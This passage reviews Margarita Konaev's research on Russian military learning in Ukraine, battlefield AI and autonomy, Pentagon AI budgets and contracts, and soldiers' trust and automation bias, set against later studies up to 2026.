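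This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 article, which described Syria as the place where Russia learned to fight a modern war. Konaev and Daniels agreed that Russian forces had been adaptable in Syria, and in eastern Ukraine in 2014, but saw little sign of it in the full-scale invasion. Scale may explain the difference. In Syria, allied militias and private contractors did the heaviest ground fighting, and Russia could experiment with small forces. In Ukraine, it had to supply and command a whole invading army.

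Konaev and Daniels also warned that adaptability might not give Ukraine an advantage in the long term, because Russia had a far larger army and a government willing to accept enormous losses.

By September 2023, Konaev and Daniels had raised their estimate of the Russian army. Ukraine's summer counteroffensive had needed three months to begin breaking through Russia's defensive lines in the south-east. In *The Russians Are Getting Better*, they argued that the army was learning. In a passage that the Atlantic Council quoted, they called the process "slow, painful, expensive, and cumbersome" but said it was producing results.

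They saw Russian learning as only one reason for Ukraine's difficulties. Their Foreign Affairs article also reviewed the difficulty of coordinating infantry, artillery and air power, Western training that had prepared Ukrainians for fast offensives, and late weapons deliveries that had given Russia time to dig in and lay mines. They advised Western governments to expect a war of attrition and to provide weapons and training that suited the way Ukraine fought best.

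The change of view was smaller than the titles suggest. The March article had already described a Russian strategy of mass and heavy losses, and the September article still described Ukraine as very good at adopting new technology. What changed, in only six months, was the assessment of whether Russia could improve. The first article now looks premature, written when a frozen front line gave little indication of what Russian units were learning.

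Later research mostly supports the second article, at least on tactics. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russian forces had adapted their tactics but still could not achieve a major breakthrough, even when they had more men, equipment and ammunition. The Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, rated Russian learning more highly than Konaev and Daniels had. Its paper *Beyond Lessons Learned* argued that by 2026 Russia had improved its use of drones, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, and that Russia's most important innovation was its system for learning from battle.

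*Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, was more sceptical, contrasting flexible tactics with rigid command at higher levels. In June 2026 the New York Times quoted RUSI researcher Jack Watling as writing that Russian combat performance was waning and that Ukrainian gains had turned the tide. Watling's assessment does not refute the September article, because an army can learn useful lessons and still get worse if it loses experienced soldiers faster than it can train new ones. But it shows that the improvement Konaev and Daniels saw in 2023 did not reliably indicate who would have the advantage three years later.

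### AI and autonomy on the battlefield

Konaev dealt with AI in the war more directly in *AI and Autonomous Technologies in the War in Ukraine*, an October 2023 paper for CNA. She thought it "incorrect or at least premature" to conclude that either side was using AI at scale, although reports from the front and excitement about chatbots had created the impression that it was everywhere in the war. She considered it more likely that both sides were using it for certain tasks and under certain conditions.

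Her main reason was the quality of the evidence. A news report might show that someone had used a system, but seldom how often, and open sources could not cover classified missions. Ukraine was reportedly using AI aboard drones, in facial recognition and in cyber defence. But American and allied forces outside the country had developed and run most of the more advanced systems, such as those that combined commercial and secret data to guide targeting. Private companies supplied much of the technology and gained battlefield data they could use to improve their products.

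Konaev found less reliable information about Russia. Some evidence suggested that Russian operators had tried to use AI in disinformation campaigns, as she and Bendett had expected. Russian forces also used many loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. These weapons can work without AI, so their frequent use is poor evidence of AI at scale. None of this resembled the AI-run network of soldiers, drones and electronic warfare that Konaev and Bendett had thought possible in 2019.

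In the rest of the paper, Konaev asked whether AI and autonomous weapons had made the war more likely to turn nuclear or draw in other countries, and whether confidence-building measures between the United States and Russia could reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She and Bendett discussed the technology of the war again in January 2024 on a CNA podcast episode, *Tomorrow's Technology in the Ukraine War*, which covered its effects on the battlefield and the role of private companies.

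Her caution has held up fairly well. Ukraine said in 2023 that it was already using drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight (CNAS, 2025), but that claim does not establish how many drones worked this way or how often. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology was not good enough. It used a strict American military definition, under which a system must pursue goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings.

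Weapons can take over part of the job well before they meet that standard. Russia has given priority to target recognition and to what CSIS calls "autonomous terminal functions", which let a drone complete the last part of an attack by itself. If an operator has already picked the target, jamming the drone's radio link during that last part may no longer protect the target.

Investigators say that no person chose the final target in the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026. If they are right, the weapon did more than finish an attack an operator had begun. One strike doesn't establish use at scale, and a weapon that selects a target may still not meet the definition CSIS used. But selecting a target is a more serious form of autonomy than anything Konaev could attribute to Russia in 2023, when her main examples were disinformation and loitering munitions.

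## American military AI and soldiers' trust in machines

### The Pentagon's research budget

Konaev had to infer Russian military research from civilian papers and patents, but the US Department of Defense describes much of its research publicly because Congress has to approve the money. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (2020), Konaev, Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk, Tina Huang and Ilya Rahkovsky used those descriptions to find out what the Pentagon was trying to build. The study came in two parts, one on budgets and one on strategy.

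They worked from the "justification books" for 2020, in which the Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency, explain the purpose and cost of each programme. They included basic, applied and advanced research but left out the later stages of development, when the military turns a prototype into equipment it can field, so their figures are well below the Pentagon's total spending on AI.

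Konaev and her colleagues found the relevant research by searching the books for two lists of keywords. The AI list included "machine learning", "neural network" and "computer vision", and the autonomy list included "unmanned", "swarm" and "human-machine teaming". At the most detailed level, the books had 2,312 entries, which the team called components. Of these, 789 matched the autonomy list, 287 the AI list, and 198 matched both.

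Adding up the spending was harder. Component costs were missing for some projects, so their sum was probably too low. Counting the cost of whole programmes could give a total that was far too high, because it included unrelated research. The team published several estimates and advised readers to treat them as a guide to priorities. The table gives two of them for 2018 to 2020, in billions of dollars. The maximum counts the full cost of every matching programme, plus any matching work inside other programmes. The autonomy and AI figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

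| | Autonomy, components | Autonomy, maximum | AI, components | AI, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Navy | 4.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Air Force | 2.9 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| DARPA | 4.9 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Total | 15.5 | 23.4 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

More than two-thirds of the money for AI research also counted as autonomy research, and Konaev and her colleagues worried that this left little for uses such as cyber defence. The real overlap is probably smaller, because the autonomy keywords included "algorithm" and "predictive", which could appear in the description of almost any AI project, and the AI keywords included "autonomous vehicle".

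Their other budget finding, that the Pentagon spent less on basic AI research than it seemed to, is sounder. Three large programmes accounted for about 80% of the apparent total, and much of their work had nothing to do with AI. One of them, an Air Force programme for university research, had a budget of $1.15 billion over seven years, but none of its six components contained an AI keyword.

Konaev and her colleagues sorted the research into unmanned systems, information processing, decision support and targeting. The Army, for example, wanted software that could manoeuvre combat vehicles alongside soldiers, and the Navy wanted a system that would gather intelligence from many sources and work out the best response. All four areas included human-machine teaming, in which people and AI-enabled systems share a task. The researchers concluded that the Pentagon wanted AI to support people rather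 than replace them. The books support that conclusion, though officials writing for Congress had good reason to stress human control.

DARPA hoped that machines would become "trusted partners to human operators", but the team found little research on what would make people trust them. The word "trust" appeared in only 18 of the 789 autonomy components and 11 of the 287 AI components.

In the second part, Konaev and colleagues argued that the main short-term dangers were AI that failed to work as promised and inexperienced troops who misused it. For instance, an unmanned boat sent to deceive an enemy in the South China Sea might cause an unintended escalation. They recommended training units in how their systems could fail. They also thought the Pentagon undervalued AI for maintenance and supply, which was relatively safe and already available.

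### Too little trust and too much

Four months later, Konaev and two of the same co-authors addressed trust in a separate report, *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021). They defined trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do the tasks set for it. They wanted "calibration", meaning that a person relies on a machine as much as its abilities in that situation justify, rather than for soldiers simply to trust machines more.

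They divided the influences on trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust comes from a person's age, personality or culture. Situational trust depends on the task and the person's state of mind, and people under stress or doing several things at once tend to rely on a machine too much. Learned trust comes from experience. People lose confidence quickly when a machine makes an early mistake, but long experience with a reliable one can make them careless. Training can make people more alert to faults, but it can also make them so used to the machine that they stop checking it.

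The evidence on culture was the least consistent. In a survey of 18,000 adults, 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. But in an earlier study of attitudes to robots, Americans were the most positive group. National differences in trust may therefore depend heavily on what the question is about.

When people trust a capable machine too little, they leave it unused, a problem researchers call a trust gap. Konaev and her co-authors noted that people often prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally do better. Too much trust produces automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. They may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission).

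Both kinds of error appeared when researchers tested 25 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed 55% of the automation failures, such as wrongly loaded altitude data. Every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire alarm, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. The more experienced pilots were worse at noticing failures. The experiment was small, but this last result suggests that practice alone may not solve the problem.

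Squad X, a DARPA experiment, shows how too little or too much trust could affect soldiers on patrol. Infantry moved through desert and mock city blocks while drones and ground robots scouted ahead. AI combined their reports and sent the results to the soldiers' handheld devices. If the system raises two false alarms early on, the soldiers may ignore a correct warning about the next street and walk into an ambush. If it has been right all morning, they may leave a doorway unchecked because the screen shows no threat there, or fire at a civilian it has marked as an enemy. Konaev and her co-authors used Squad X only to illustrate too little trust.

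Their main example of too much trust was a friendly-fire incident on 2 April 2003. Two US Navy jets were returning from a mission over Baghdad when an American Patriot air defence system misidentified the first jet as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired within seconds, killing the jet's pilot. Konaev and her co-authors traced the error to all three kinds of trust. Patriot operators were young and junior, they were expecting Iraqi chemical attacks, and their training had given them little practice in telling friendly aircraft from missiles.

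Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". But the order was to make the launchers ready, which in automatic mode was enough to make them fire. An officer who trusted the radar exactly as much as it deserved could still have made this mistake if he had misunderstood the mode. Clearer controls might have saved the pilot even if no one's trust in automation had changed.

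### What engineers can fix

Konaev and her co-authors thought the Pentagon relied too heavily on engineering to create trust. They accepted that systems had to be reliable and explainable, but argued that researchers also had to study the people using them. Konaev and Chahal repeated the argument in CSET's *Building trust in human-machine teams*.

The budget count is weak support for the claim. Konaev and her colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that some programme descriptions used related words such as "reliability" and "explainability" without mentioning trust. Many of the components also had no human teammate to study. The team could not identify the human-machine teaming programmes by keyword, so the share of those that dealt with trust is unknown. Better support comes from the team's own reading of the programmes and from outside experts, including some at the Pentagon, who largely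 agreed with the team.

The experiments they cited gave mixed results. In one set of simulations, a robotic mule accompanied a squad of soldiers. People understood it best when it displayed its aim, reasoning and the likely outcome, but this information did not stop their trust from falling when it made errors. In another experiment, a robot's explanations made no significant difference to trust as long as the robot was reliable. Both results suggest that the engineers were right to work on reliability first.

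An Army study of automated driving supports Konaev's position. Researchers sorted people into four groups by personality, background and first impressions of the technology, and found that the groups reacted differently to the same automation. A display that suits one driver may therefore be useless to another. Machines that keep learning pose another difficulty, because they may change after a soldier has learned what to expect from them.

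The report recommended seven lines of research, including tests under realistic military conditions, joint work with allies, and studies of whether explanations matter once a machine is reliable. One of the most practical recommendations concerned workload. RAND researchers had estimated that supply convoys in which driverless trucks followed a crewed one would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. But the remaining soldiers would have more to watch and decide, and they might be worse at noticing a fault because people make more automation-bias errors when they are busy.

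Much of the report's evidence came from autopilots and older rule-based software. Konaev and her co-authors said they couldn't predict whether people would trust machine learning more because it was sophisticated, or less because they couldn't understand it. The Air Force was less cautious in its publicity. In December 2020, an AI co-pilot controlled the sensors and navigation on a U-2 reconnaissance flight, which the Air Force's acquisition chief called putting AI "safely in command". Konaev opened *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, a book chapter on science fiction and trust, with this flight. Two months after the flight, *Trusted Partners* described current systems as largely tools, not true teammates.

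### Commanders and programmers

Konaev put the argument more sharply to military readers in *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (Defense One, 2020). She warned that commanders who did not trust an AI system's advice would be reluctant to follow it, so the military could lose the speed and precision it was paying for. If officers from one allied country trusted these systems less than officers from another, their forces might also struggle to fight together. The article dealt almost entirely with too little trust and left out automation bias, although the budget study had covered both.

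In a second article for Defense One, Konaev asked whether AI professionals were willing to work for the Pentagon. Thousands of Google employees had protested in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven. But in a CSET survey of 160 AI professionals, only 7% felt extremely negative about Pentagon AI projects, which suggested that such opposition was less common than it had seemed from the protest. Konaev proposed that the Pentagon talk more about human-machine teaming, which might reassure people who feared they would be building "autonomous killer drones".

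Aiken, Kagan and Page, not Konaev, ran the survey, which they reported in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). They emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and 4% replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% were positive about working on a Pentagon AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. The sample matched the wider workforce in location, type of work and size of employer, but people who disliked the military may have been less likely to reply.

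Konaev also noted that 67% were "not at all familiar" with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and took this as a sign of poor communication. The figure is less surprising given that the Pentagon had adopted the principles only in February 2020, a month before the survey began.

A RAND survey found more unease about particular uses. According to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, 71% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. The two results are compatible, because someone can be willing to do disaster relief work or basic research for the Pentagon and still object to such a weapon.

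### Purchases, allies and rivals

Konaev wrote *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* (2023) with Fedasiuk, Jack Corrigan, Ellen Lu, Alex Stephenson, Helen Toner and Rebecca Gelles. The paper compares contracts that the two militaries published between April and November 2020. Unlike research budgets, which show what a military hopes to have, contracts show what it is paying suppliers to provide.

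They found 300 American AI contracts with 249 suppliers and 119 Chinese contracts with 102 suppliers. Both militaries seemed most interested in autonomous vehicles and in intelligence and surveillance, and neither appeared to be buying much AI for command and control. Universities won 14% of the Chinese contracts but only 3% of the American ones. Most of the American suppliers were small defence companies, and only 36 won more than one contract.

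The CSET team warned that eight months during the pandemic might not be typical, that many purchases fitted none of its seven categories, and that the two countries buy equipment in very different ways. The totals also depend on the rules for selecting contracts. Another CSET study, of Chinese purchases in 2020, analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts, nearly three times the 119 counted for China in this comparison. The figures of 300 and 119 therefore don't show that the United States was buying more AI than China, and secret purchases would not appear in either total.

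Later evidence supports the finding that contracts were spread across many Chinese suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 Chinese military AI awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organizations. Only 338 of these won more than one award, although established state companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers. Later work gives less support to the finding on command and control. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* advises Washington to prepare for Chinese AI that helps commanders make decisions.

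CSET's *The Path of Least Resistance* (2021) recommended that allies begin with joint AI projects in supply and maintenance, because technical, bureaucratic and political barriers hindered cooperation. Its *Quad AI* (2022) assessed AI in the United States, Australia, Japan and India, which had promised an open alternative to China's approach to technology. Its 2023 brief found that South Korea excelled at making semiconductors and was a world leader in AI patents.

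Konaev probably also co-wrote a 2023 report on confidence-building measures for AI, led by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. CSET lists it among work related to her and says two of its researchers helped write it. Confidence-building measures are steps rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The report proposed six: crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels showing where content came from, joint safety testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

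### Is trust the main obstacle?

By 2026 the American military was using AI on a larger scale than Konaev's 2020 warning about reluctant commanders had suggested. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that image-recognition software raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

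Konaev's other warning, about automation bias, matters more at this speed because busy people under stress are the most likely to accept a wrong answer. To judge whether operators trusted the system too much, one would need to know how often it was wrong and how often they noticed, which the number of targets processed does not show.

People who use a system do not always trust it. A commander may use one because of an order or because the alternative is slower. In survey experiments, military officers have supported adopting AI-enabled weapons that they did not trust, and their moral beliefs and education also affected their views.

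Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to wider use: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He does not include trust. His main case is the autonomous drone, which has severe technical problems that more trust from soldiers would not fix. The best object-recognition software that can run on a small device performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions, and reasoning models take too long to decide in combat.

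Procurement is another plausible limit. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) questioned whether the Pentagon could spend its new money fast enough to keep up with the technology. The Decoder reported that CSET researchers saw slow purchasing and disputes with AI companies such as Anthropic as American weaknesses against China. Steckler illustrates the slow pace of change with the Army's fitness test, which took twelve years to replace.

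Much of this is consistent with Konaev's account. In 2020 she and her colleagues already wrote that technical, organizational and budgetary barriers would stop many projects. They also defined trust partly as confidence in a machine's reliability, so a soldier who refuses to use an unreliable drone has judged it correctly. But if every failure of reliability also counts as a problem of trust, the claim that trust limits adoption becomes very hard to disprove. Testing it would require finding a system that works well and has reached the troops but that they still refuse to use. It is not possible to identify one from the research budgets or the purchasing records.

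The two views agree most on testing. Steckler concludes that trust "will ultimately dictate the scale" of AI's use, and he warns that cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption. Researchers cited in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* likewise think operators need better education and systems need to be more reliable before commanders can consistently trust AI. Pentagon guidance puts more emphasis on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force, and he has ordered a "wartime approach to blockers". If officials treat testing as one of those blockers, equipment may arrive sooner, but soldiers will know less about when to rely on it.
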